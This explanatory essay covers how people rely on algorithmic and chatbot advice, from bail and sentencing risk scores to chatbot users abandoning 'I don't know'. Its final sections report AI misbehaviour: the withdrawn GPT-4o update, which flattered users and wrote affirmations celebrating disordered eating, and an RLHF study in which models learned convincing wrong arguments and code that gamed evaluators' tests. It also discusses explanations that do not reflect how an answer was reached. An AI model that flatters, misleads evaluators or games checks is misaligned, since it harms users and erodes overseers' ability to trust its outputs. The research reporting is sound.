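Virginia's legislature appoints judges for eight-year terms, so they have less to fear from voters. The state began using risk scores in sentencing in the early 2000s. For drug, larceny and fraud offences, the aim was to keep the 25% of eligible offenders with the lowest scores out of prison or jail, or to shorten their time there. If a defendant scored below the cut-off, the front of the sentencing worksheets had a ticked box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". The exact score was on a later page.

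The box influenced sentences. Stevenson and Doleac found that defendants just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail than those just above it, and received sentences about 23% shorter. But judges gave an alternative to fewer than half of the people recommended for one. Use of the scores shifted punishment from low scorers to high scorers without reducing the total. In the published version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) report no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

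Part of the reason is that judges systematically departed from the scores. Young people reoffend more, so they get higher scores, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. After Virginia introduced the scores, the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 rose by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. According to Stevenson and Doleac's simulations, it would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. Full compliance would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young.

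Reoffending is also hard to predict. Even a score that Stevenson and Doleac built themselves, under favourable conditions, explained less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended. Judges used Virginia's scores less over time, perhaps because they had not found them helpful.

A separate Virginia tool for sex offenders gives some support to the idea that risk scores give judges cover for leniency. A high score raised the maximum sentence in the guidelines and no score lowered it, yet sentences became shorter on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges a "political shield" for leniency they had previously thought too risky. Judges they interviewed said that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than locking up someone who would not have reoffended. The evidence is thin because sex offenders made up only 3% of the cases. Sentences may also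 have become shorter because the scores persuaded judges that many of these defendants were less dangerous than they had assumed.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

Checking whether a judge was right to override a score requires knowing what the defendant would have done if released. Court records show this only for defendants whom judges released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because the judge's decision determines which cases have a recorded outcome.

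Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants and releases 80, of whom 12 offend or miss court, a rate of 15%. An algorithm would also have released 80 people, including 70 of those the judge released, and 9 of those 70 offend or miss court. The judge jailed the other ten people the algorithm would have released. If none of those ten would have offended or missed court, the algorithm's rate is 9 out of 80, or about 11%. If all ten would have, it is 19 out of 80, or about 24%. So the records can't show whether the judge did better or worse than the algorithm.

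Albright avoided the problem by studying only judges' decisions, which the records show in full. Stevenson and Doleac measured new felony convictions within three years of sentencing for everyone sentenced, including people who spent part of that time in prison. That measure shows whether the policy reduced crime, but not which overrides were mistakes.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied the overrides directly, using 37,855 cases that came before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. When they filled in the missing outcomes with the best and worst possibilities, as in the example above, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

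They narrowed this range by using the court's rota. Defendants who arrived at the same time got whichever judge was on duty, so lenient and strict judges saw similar people. The outcomes for a judge who released nearly everyone therefore included those of people a strict judge would have detained. No judge released all defendants, so the researchers plotted each judge's rate of defendant misconduct against their release rate and extended the line to 100% release, which gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7%. They repeated the calculation for defendants below each risk score to estimate how the algorithm would have done at any release rate.

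Researchers could compare each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants. The release rates have to match because a strict judge may have less misconduct simply by releasing fewer people. At the same rate, a difference in misconduct shows whether the judge or the algorithm was better at choosing whom to release.

### Good and bad overrides

Judges in this city overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. The misconduct rate among the defendants they released was on average 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rate. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that 69% did worse than if they had picked people at random. The 69% estimate is less certain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points.

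The court had trained these judges in how the scoring worked, and each report listed the facts behind the score, so a judge could recalculate it. Every judge had this information, so the study can't show whether they would have done better or worse without it. It does show that people can know exactly how a score works and still override it badly. As with the radiologists who gave good predictions too little weight, the cause isn't necessarily algorithm aversion.

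The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues and in similar cases, and they had similar experience and politics. Having worked in law enforcement was the only background characteristic that clearly predicted performance. Former officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the more skilled group.

The two groups used information outside the score differently. Less skilled judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address. They also overreacted to other people's crimes. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the research, shows that after less skilled judges heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, their release rates for other defendants fell by around 12 points. More skilled judges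 showed no such pattern. In a survey, the more skilled judges said they paid attention to defendants' mental health, drug use and ability to pay. Less skilled judges gave more importance to demographic facts, including race.

These results fit the algebra of Tapestry's allocators, in which a person improves a recommendation only by adding something it lacks and giving that addition the right weight. Performance was stable enough for a judge's earlier cases to predict later ones, but the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify most of the skilled ones reliably. A chief judge who used these estimates to decide who could override recommendations would restrict some good judges and let some bad ones keep overriding.

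*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that varied whether a judge saw the Public Safety Assessment and its recommendation in 1,891 first-arrest cases. The judge agreed with the recommendation about 6 percentage points more often after seeing it, but did not make significantly better decisions.

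Randomisation lets us compare decisions made with and without the score even though some outcomes are missing. Suppose there are 100 cases in each group, and that in each group the same unknown number of people, G, would commit a crime if released without bail. Without the score, the judge releases 70 people without bail and 14 of them offend, which leaves 56 correct releases. With the score, the judge releases 75 and 15 offend, which leaves 60. The number of harmless people who needlessly got bail is (100 − G) − 56 in the first group and (100 − G) − 60 in the second. G cancels out when we subtract, so the score spared four people unnecessary bail but led to one more offence.

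No court had acted on the scores alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could calculate only a range of possible results for the tool without a judge. Even so, the range showed that following every recommendation would have imposed unnecessary cash bail on more people than the judge did. They prefer the judge to the tool if one unnecessary bail is at least 1.8 times as bad as one missed offence. Below that ratio, the data do not show which is better.

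The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the tool with its official cut-offs, which were harsher than the judge's decisions. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the cut-off to match each judge's release rate, so they tested only how well the tool ranked defendants. A tool can rank defendants well and still recommend bail for too many of them. The Wisconsin results are also interim and come from a single county, and the researchers present them as an illustration of their method.

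### When an override serves another lawful aim

Judges might reply that some overrides look like mistakes only because the score leaves out something the law lets them consider. This reply is strong in sentencing, because Virginia's scores measured the risk of reoffending, while a sentence may also reflect how much someone is to blame. A judge who keeps a 19-year-old with a high score out of prison may agree with the prediction but think prison would be unjust. Anyone who evaluated that decision by reoffending alone would count it as an error.

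In bail hearings, it is harder to defend overriding an algorithm on the grounds that the judge had other goals. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges may consider a defendant's circumstances only if they bear on the risk of misconduct. Judges could still legitimately care more about some kinds of misconduct than others, so the researchers repeated their comparison of judges with the algorithm using only missed court dates, only new arrests, and only violent arrests. The results were similar. When they weighted each offence by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. They also checked whether judges were giving up accuracy to treat white and non-white defendants more equally. About a third of judges produced smaller racial gaps than the algorithm, but these tended to be the more accurate judges.

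Judges' other aims can also hide unequal treatment. Stevenson and Doleac found no effect on racial disparities across Virginia. But disparities grew in the courts where the scores had most influence, partly because judges there were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards black defendants with the same scores. The law recognises youth as a reason for leniency, but not race. To tell the two apart, a court has to record why a judge departed from the score. Virginia requires a written reason when a sentence falls outside the guidelines, but in Kentucky a couple of words over the phone were enough.

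### Audits and retraining

Missing outcomes also limit what outsiders can learn from a published formula. An auditor can check that staff added the points correctly and that nobody used a forbidden fact, such as race, but can't calculate from ordinary court records how often the score is right, because there are no outcomes for detained people. The method that Angelova and colleagues used requires many judges, a rota that assigns cases almost at random, and detailed records of every score and decision, so a small county with two judges can't use it.

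Retraining has the same problem. Suppose 100 defendants have another case pending, and 40 of them would get into trouble if released. Judges release only the 30 who seem most reliable, perhaps because an employer has vouched for them, and 6 of the 30 get into trouble. A developer who updates the score from these records will see that 20% of released defendants with a pending case got into trouble, half the true rate for the whole group, and will cut the points for a pending case. If judges then trust the new score and release people without checking for an employer, more of them will get into trouble. In this feedback loop, the judges' good overrides make the next version of the score worse.

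Courts could reduce the problem by recording what judges knew and by comparing judges with different release rates. More lenient recommendations would also help, since each additional release adds an outcome that would otherwise be missing. Kentucky's law probably had this effect, although the legislature passed it to reduce the jail population.

### A policy change inside the software

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used a risk tool since 2012 to help decide which migrants to detain. *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) was the first publication to explain how the tool worked, using documents obtained only after freedom-of-information requests and a federal lawsuit. The documents also showed that supervisors had often overridden the tool's recommendations, and that ICE had told them they could do so on the basis of local detention policy. ICE then changed the points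 and cut-offs to reduce overrides, and characteristics that had counted as low risk became moderate risk. When an agency adjusts a score to reduce overrides, the score comes to reflect what staff prefer, which may have little to do with who is dangerous or likely to abscond.

ICE made a bigger change in June 2017. Until then, the tool could recommend release, detention or referral to a supervisor. ICE removed the release option and cut referrals by two-thirds, so the tool recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten. In *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, Hausman (2025) found that actual releases fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. Officers followed detention recommendations at nearly the same rate as before, although the tool now made many more of them. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who released someone against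 the recommendation.

ICE officers had almost never overridden a recommendation to detain, whereas the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city rejected more than half of such recommendations. Hausman suggests the difference may come from the judges' independence, since ICE officers answer to their supervisors. ICE changed the tool's flight-risk scores at the same time as its recommendations, so Hausman can't separate the two effects the way Albright could in Kentucky.

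Kentucky's legislature and ICE both changed how many people stayed in detention by changing a recommendation. The legislature passed a law, which residents could read and ask their representatives to change, while ICE edited software without publishing the new rule. Publishing it might not have changed how officers responded to it, but migrants' lawyers would have known that the tool could no longer recommend release and could have told a court.

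## Chatbot users who stop saying "I don't know"

Judges must rule on bail and doctors must choose a treatment even when they are unsure, but someone who asks a chatbot a question can still say "I don't know". The accuracy formula for yes/no decisions leaves out this option because it covers only accepting and rejecting advice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people that tested whether people still say "I don't know" when a chatbot can supply an answer.

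### Film questions that the chatbot got wrong

All participants answered the same six questions about visual details in films. One was about the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and another was about the vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Few people remember these details or mention them online, so a language model trained mostly on online text tends to make up an answer. The model in the experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time.

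Participants could decline to answer any question. The researchers counted a blank, an "I don't know" or random typing as declining, but a hesitant guess such as "green?" as an answer. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot declined 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. The chatbot had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded wrong answers from the same model. This time the figures were 44% and 3%.

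The last three experiments also varied whether participants earned money for being right.

| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | Declined, without and with chatbot | Correct, without and with chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third (812 people), advice on request | No | 17% and 1% | 28% and 10% |
| Third | Yes | 21% and 2% | 33% and 17% |
| Fourth (843 people), advice on request | No | 32% and 2% | 28% and 11% |
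| Fourth | Yes | 41% and 8% | 27% and 16% |
| Fifth (853 people), advice always shown | No | 35% and 1% | 27% and 7% |
| Fifth | Yes | 39% and 7% | 27% and 14% |

Among unpaid participants in these three experiments, average accuracy fell from 27.5% to 9.2%. News reports, such as Constantin's (2026) *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, put this fall beside the drop in "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3%. The two figures come from different experiments, so no single group of participants showed both.

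The chatbot also led people to give wrong answers to questions they would otherwise have got right. In the fourth experiment, out of every 100 questions, unpaid people without the chatbot got 28 right, declined 32 and got 40 wrong. With it, they got 11 right, declined 2 and got 87 wrong. Of the 47 additional wrong answers, 30 correspond to questions people would otherwise have declined and 17 to questions they would have got right.

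The scoring may have exaggerated the loss of right answers. Monica drives a blue Toyota Aygo, but the researchers also accepted "a car", and they accepted green, brown or blue as the colour of a cartoon turtle. Someone who guessed vaguely could therefore be marked right, while someone who copied the chatbot's "Fiat 500" was marked wrong. This problem doesn't affect the fall in "I don't know" answers.

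Only the third experiment measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. Unpaid participants without the chatbot averaged 29.6 and were right 28% of the time, so their confidence roughly matched their accuracy, although they weren't asked for a probability. Those with it averaged 75.9 but were right 10% of the time. Participants without the chatbot had low confidence even when they gave an answer. If they had rated their confidence at zero whenever they declined to answer, their average for the remaining questions would still have been only about 36.

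In the fifth experiment, the advice appeared automatically beside every question, much as search engines now put AI summaries above their results. People declined to answer about as rarely as in the fourth experiment, where they had to request the advice. This comparison is less informative than it seems because both groups saw the advice on nearly every question. Unpaid participants in the fourth experiment requested it on an average of 5.3 of the six questions.

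### Paying people to be right

Paid participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. An answer with probability p of being right earns 10 × (2p − 1) cents on average, so people should decline whenever p is below 50%.

People with the chatbot lost money by answering so often. In the fifth experiment, paid participants without the chatbot got 27% of questions right and 34% wrong, and lost about 4 cents over the six questions. Those with it got 14% right and 79% wrong, and lost about 39 cents.

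Pay did make people more careful with the chatbot. They requested its advice less often, and they got more answers right in all three experiments. In the last two, pay made no difference to the accuracy of people without the chatbot, so the improvement probably came from resisting bad advice. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that pay would make people decline to answer more often and that the chatbot would weaken this effect, but they found no sign of weakening. In the fourth experiment, for example, pay raised the share of declined questions by 9 points without the chatbot and 6 points with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

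The researchers conclude that the chatbot changes people's willingness to use their own judgement but not their ability to do so. The results only partly support this, because paid people with the chatbot still got about half as many answers right as paid people without it. At most 60 cents was at stake, and larger rewards or the risk of embarrassment might have narrowed the gap further.

### Cognitive surrender

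In January 2026, Shaw and Nave introduced the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which someone hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about the result, as when using a calculator.

The three experiments, with 1,372 people in total, used puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10. Participants could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others.

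In the first experiment, participants' accuracy rose by about 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and fell by about 15 when it was wrong. These figures understate the chatbot's effect on people who used it, because participants consulted it on only about half the puzzles. In the second experiment, participants with no time limit were right 47% of the time on a puzzle without the chatbot. Those who consulted it at least twice solved 80% of the puzzles when it was right and 20% when it was wrong.

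Across the three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer adopted it 73% of the time, which Shaw and Nave classify as surrender. They rejected it and solved the puzzle 20% of the time, which Shaw and Nave classify as offloading. The other 7% of the time, they rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong. The surrender label assumes a good deal about what people were thinking, since it also covers those who read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing, and those who would have given the tempting answer anyway. The fall in accuracy is better evidence of the chatbot's influence, because it is measured against people who worked alone.

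Some people resisted the chatbot by hardly using it. In the second experiment, 170 of 485 participants consulted it once or never, and their accuracy did not depend on whether the chatbot was right. They trusted AI less than frequent users did and enjoyed effortful thinking more, but scored no higher on an intelligence test. Others consulted the chatbot and rejected its mistakes. In the combined data, people one standard deviation higher in trust had about four times the odds of adopting a wrong answer instead of correcting it. The odds were lower for people who scored higher on intelligence or enjoyed thinking more. These are correlations, and intelligence did not predict who followed the chatbot in the second experiment.

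The third experiment added pay and feedback. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it. The table shows how often people followed the chatbot after consulting it.

| Group | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pay or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 points |
| Pay and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 points |

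Few other measures have widened this gap so much, but people still followed more than half of the wrong answers. The experiment can't separate the effect of pay from that of feedback. In ordinary use, someone who asks a chatbot about a historical date or a side effect seldom finds out a few seconds later whether the answer was right.

### When deferring makes sense

If a chatbot is usually right, a sensible user would say "I don't know" less often. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is "not inherently irrational", and by their figures even a mediocre chatbot raises the average score. Marcoccia and colleagues tried to avoid this objection by choosing questions the chatbot got wrong. They argue that deferring to such advice can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool.

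That argument doesn't account for what participants knew. They had no record of how well the chatbot answered questions about film details, so most would have had to judge it by their experience with other chatbots and other questions. If a paid participant believed it was right 80% of the time, they would expect to earn 6 cents on average by copying its answer. Copying would then be a reasonable choice based on a wrong belief. On this reading, the experiments show that people fail to recognise the kinds of question on which a usually reliable chatbot becomes unreliable.

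This explanation doesn't fully account for the results either. Paying people didn't change what they knew about the chatbot, but it made them consult it less and get more answers right. So some of the deference was probably an attempt to save effort. Deferring for that reason may be reasonable when nothing is at stake, as the account based on the effort of checking implies.

The experiments also can't show how often chatbots mislead people in daily life, because the researchers fixed the error rates. Suppose users accept 80% of the wrong answers they get. Out of 1,000 questions, they would accept 400 wrong answers from a chatbot that errs on half of them, and 24 from one that errs on 3%. The experiments provide an estimate of only the acceptance rate, which may not stay at 80%, since people who rarely meet a mistake have less reason to look for one. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that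 nobody has tested whether "I don't know" disappears to the same degree when the advice is usually right.

Better models would have helped with most of the film questions. In July 2026, the researchers asked GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash the same questions. All three failed to name Monica's car but were often right about the rest. As chatbots improve, a growing share of users' mistakes will come from unusual questions like the one about the car. Chatbots' answers to these questions look much the same as their answers to easy ones. Several forms of transparency aim to show users the difference.

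### "I'm not sure, but..."

The simplest form is a hedge, a phrase that expresses uncertainty. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked 404 people eight difficult yes/no medical questions. Participants could use any resource, and most also saw a fictional AI search engine's answers, which included links and were right on half the questions. One group saw no hedges. For two other groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

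| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| Answers without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| Impersonal hedges | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| First-person hedges | 90.2% | 47.8% |

First-person hedges reduced acceptance of wrong answers from 67% to 52% without reducing acceptance of right ones. Overall accuracy rose from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges produced a smaller improvement that could be due to chance. The researchers had not planned to analyze right and wrong AI answers separately, so those results are exploratory. Even with first-person hedges, people who saw wrong answers did much worse than people who saw no AI answers.

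The improvement is surprising because the researchers placed the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others. The hedges seem to have helped by prompting people to check. Participants in the first-person group reported doing their own internet search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. When the chatbot gave a wrong answer without a hedge, they got 43.6% of the questions right, compared with 33.0% in the group that saw no hedges. Seeing some hedged answers may have made them more careful with all of them.

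This mechanism only works when people can check the answer against something else. A hedge on an answer about Monica's car would help someone willing to look up the film, but someone with only the chatbot would still have to guess or decline. Declining would be a good result there, but Kim and colleagues required participants to answer yes or no, so their experiment can't show whether hedges lead people to say "I don't know" again.

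First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system. Their average willingness fell from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5, whereas impersonal hedges caused no such fall. A company that wants people to keep using its chatbot therefore has a reason to choose the impersonal wording, even though it is less effective.

Real chatbots may not hedge where they need to. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that the uncertainty models express in words often doesn't match their accuracy or their internal confidence. If a chatbot hedges on correct answers and states wrong ones without hedging, users who check only the hedged answers will miss the mistakes.

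### The length of an explanation

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tried to connect the wording of an answer to the model's internal confidence. For multiple-choice questions, they recorded the probability the model assigned to each option. For short-answer questions, they gave the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and recorded the probability of "true".

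The 301 participants read a model's explanation, without seeing these numbers, and estimated the chance that its answer was right. They tended to overestimate accuracy when they read the models' ordinary explanations. A second experiment varied how much doubt the explanations expressed and how long they were. Longer explanations made people more confident, even though the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

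When the researchers considered only explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants estimated the reliability of answers more accurately (better calibration) and were better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones (better resolution). But more accurate estimates don't guarantee better decisions.

The method can only help with mistakes in which the model has low internal confidence. If a model assigns a high probability to a false answer, matching the wording to that probability will make the answer sound certain.

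Shortening explanations would remove some unearned confidence, but also material that people could check. Sunnie Kim led a second experiment that tested the effect of removing explanations entirely.

### Sources and visible contradictions

In that experiment, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional chatbot answered each question and got half of them wrong. Its answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both, or neither.

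| Shown with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

The gaps are small or negative because the researchers picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, as they did in many experiments with older systems. They also discouraged further questions. When a wrong answer came without sources, people said they were likely to ask a follow-up question in 65% of cases without an explanation and 28% with one.

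Sources did better, since they raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources raises agreement with right answers by 6.5 points and with wrong ones by 8.7. On these figures, the explanation improves overall accuracy if the chatbot is right more than about 57% of the time. A company whose chatbot is more accurate than that could justify showing both, although its users would catch fewer of the mistakes.

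Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When the chatbot was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but did not click. People chose whether to click, so other differences between the two groups may explain part of the gap. People who clicked were still wrong nearly two-thirds of the time, even though the sources were real and mostly accurate. They may have read only part of a page or missed the relevant fact.

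Some participants took the mere presence of links as a sign that an answer was credible. This is risky with real chatbots. Kim and colleagues cite research in which AI search engines often made statements that their sources did not support, and users who don't open the links can't tell whether they support the answer.

The experiment also contained a natural test of whether people notice contradictions, because three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those that had consistent ones.

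The contradictions helped, but seven in ten people still gave an answer that the text they were reading disproved. The researchers had not assigned the contradictions at random, so the three questions that had them may also have differed from the other nine in other ways. Kim and colleagues suggest software that detects and highlights contradictions. In this experiment, a perfect detector would have caught only three of the twelve wrong explanations, because the other nine were consistent.

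### General warnings and highlighted passages

Many chatbots display a permanent notice that they can make mistakes. None of these experiments tested such a notice, but the accuracy formula shows the notice's main weakness. It is the same for every answer, so it gives users no reason to reject wrong answers more often than right ones. If a chatbot answers 90% of yes/no questions correctly, and a warning makes people 5 percentage points less likely to accept any answer, their accuracy falls by 4 points.

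A warning could still help if it leads people to check answers instead of just distrusting them. The hedging experiment offers some support for this, since people who saw hedges on some answers were also more careful with the others. But those hedges were new to the participants and appeared in the answers, so they had to read them. People may soon stop noticing a small-print warning that never changes.

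Warnings about particular passages look more promising. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary web search with search based on a language model. People using the language model worked faster and made comparably accurate decisions when it was right, but relied on it too much when it was wrong. In a second experiment, colour-coded highlighting of uncertainty helped people detect the errors and decide more accurately, without affecting the other outcomes. The traffic light that physicians saw beside ChatGPT's recommendations worked on the same principle. Unlike a general warning, both need a signal that tracks mistakes.

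### Step-by-step reasoning

Some chatbots also display a step-by-step account of how they reached an answer, which a user might check for mistakes. The best evidence on whether this works comes from Spitzer and colleagues' study of radiologists. The radiologists gained most from step-by-step arguments, but those who saw them followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw almost no reasoning.

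Displayed reasoning may also leave out what produced the answer. In Shaw and Nave's study, for example, hidden instructions determined the chatbot's answer, but participants saw only that answer and a short rationale. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues similarly obtained their wrong explanations by asking ChatGPT why a particular wrong answer was correct. In both cases the answer came first, and the model then produced reasons that could persuade people who did not know this.

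This can happen without anyone giving a chatbot hidden instructions. Kim and colleagues cite several studies in which language models' explanations often failed to reflect the process behind the answer. They add that users have no reliable way to check whether an explanation is faithful, and that even developers find it extremely difficult. Readers can't detect an influence by checking the steps if the explanation never mentions it, as can happen with a suggestion in the user's own question.

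Before the main experiment, the researchers watched 16 people think aloud as they answered questions with ChatGPT. Nine believed its responses explained fairly accurately how it had reached its answers, four of them because the responses were laid out step by step. Three others, who all knew a lot about language models, firmly disagreed, and one said that ChatGPT was "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation".

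Steps can be useful even if they don't describe what the model did. In the bat-and-ball puzzle, a reader can add 5 cents to $1.05 and confirm that the total is $1.10. A reader can't check what Monica drives this way, because the answer doesn't follow from anything else on the screen. They would have to watch the film or find a reliable description of the car.

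## The GPT-4o update that users liked and OpenAI withdrew

Someone who can't check what Monica drives can still give the chatbot's answer a thumbs-up, and the developer can use that rating to train the next version. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT trained partly on such ratings. The users who tried the update before release had liked it, but OpenAI withdrew it within days because the chatbot had become too flattering.

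### What OpenAI changed and what its tests showed

At the time, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI began releasing the update to its model GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

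OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats a case from Bloomberg in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them.

OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's flattery to too much attention to short-term feedback. The second, three days later, described several changes that had each looked beneficial, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of users, and a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main training signal, which had been limiting flattery. Neither explanation gives test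 scores or results with one change removed at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

Before the release, OpenAI had checked the update in several ways.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests on prepared sets of questions | Generally good, but no test for release measured flattery |
| Trial with a small number of users (an A/B test) | Users seemed to like the update |
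| Conversations with expert testers | Some felt the behaviour was slightly off or worried about tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported flattery |

OpenAI had to weigh a few testers' impressions against good scores and satisfied users. It released the update and later wrote that "this was the wrong call".

The user trial was a weak check on this update because it counted thumbs-up ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn them. If a model has learned to flatter users, the flattery that such a trial should catch will instead raise its ratings.

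The accounts don't explain why users liked the update in the trial but complained after its release. One possibility is that people in a trial see only their own conversations. Praise for a business plan may seem deserved until its author learns that the chatbot praised everyone else's plan too.

### How approval shapes a model

Developers first train a base model on a large amount of text, then train it further on examples of good replies. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt and a scoring system rates them. The training program then adjusts the model to make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. Over many rounds, the model's behaviour shifts towards whatever the scores favour.

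People can't rate every reply, so developers usually collect a sample of human judgements and train a second program, called a reward model, to predict them. The whole method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Companies combine the predicted approval with other signals. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and agreement with its published rules for model behaviour.

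An invented example shows how adding a signal can change which reply scores higher. Suppose a user describes a poor business plan. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on expected user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings make up 10% of the total, the candid reply scores 0.77 and the flattering one 0.63. If they make up 40%, the flattering reply scores 0.72 and the candid one 0.68. The flattering reply scores higher whenever ratings make up more than a third of the total, even though the candid reply still has the higher score on the main signal and nobody at the company wanted flattery.

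Approval can also mislead developers about factual answers. With p, a and b as in the accuracy formula,

approval = p·a + (1 − p)·b

Suppose a chatbot is right 60% of the time, and people approve of 80% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. Its overall approval rate is 68%. An update that makes it right 70% of the time raises approval to 71%. Another update leaves its accuracy at 60% but makes its wrong answers more convincing, so that people approve of 60% of them. That raises approval to 72%, so a developer who compared the two updates by approval would choose the second.

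### An experiment on convincing wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect with two small language models. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote short computer programs.

The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model imitated the judgements of people who had assessed answers and arguments of this kind. The other imitated the general preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies. There were too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a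 few simple tests.

They then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge outputs from before and after training, without saying which was which. Readers had three minutes for each answer and could consult the passage, while programmers had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and training | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
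|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% and 45.7% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators did worse than chance. They didn't put in less effort, since readers used their full three minutes both times and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work.

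Before training, the question-answering model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which made its mistakes easier to spot. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. Training also made the model-written programs harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

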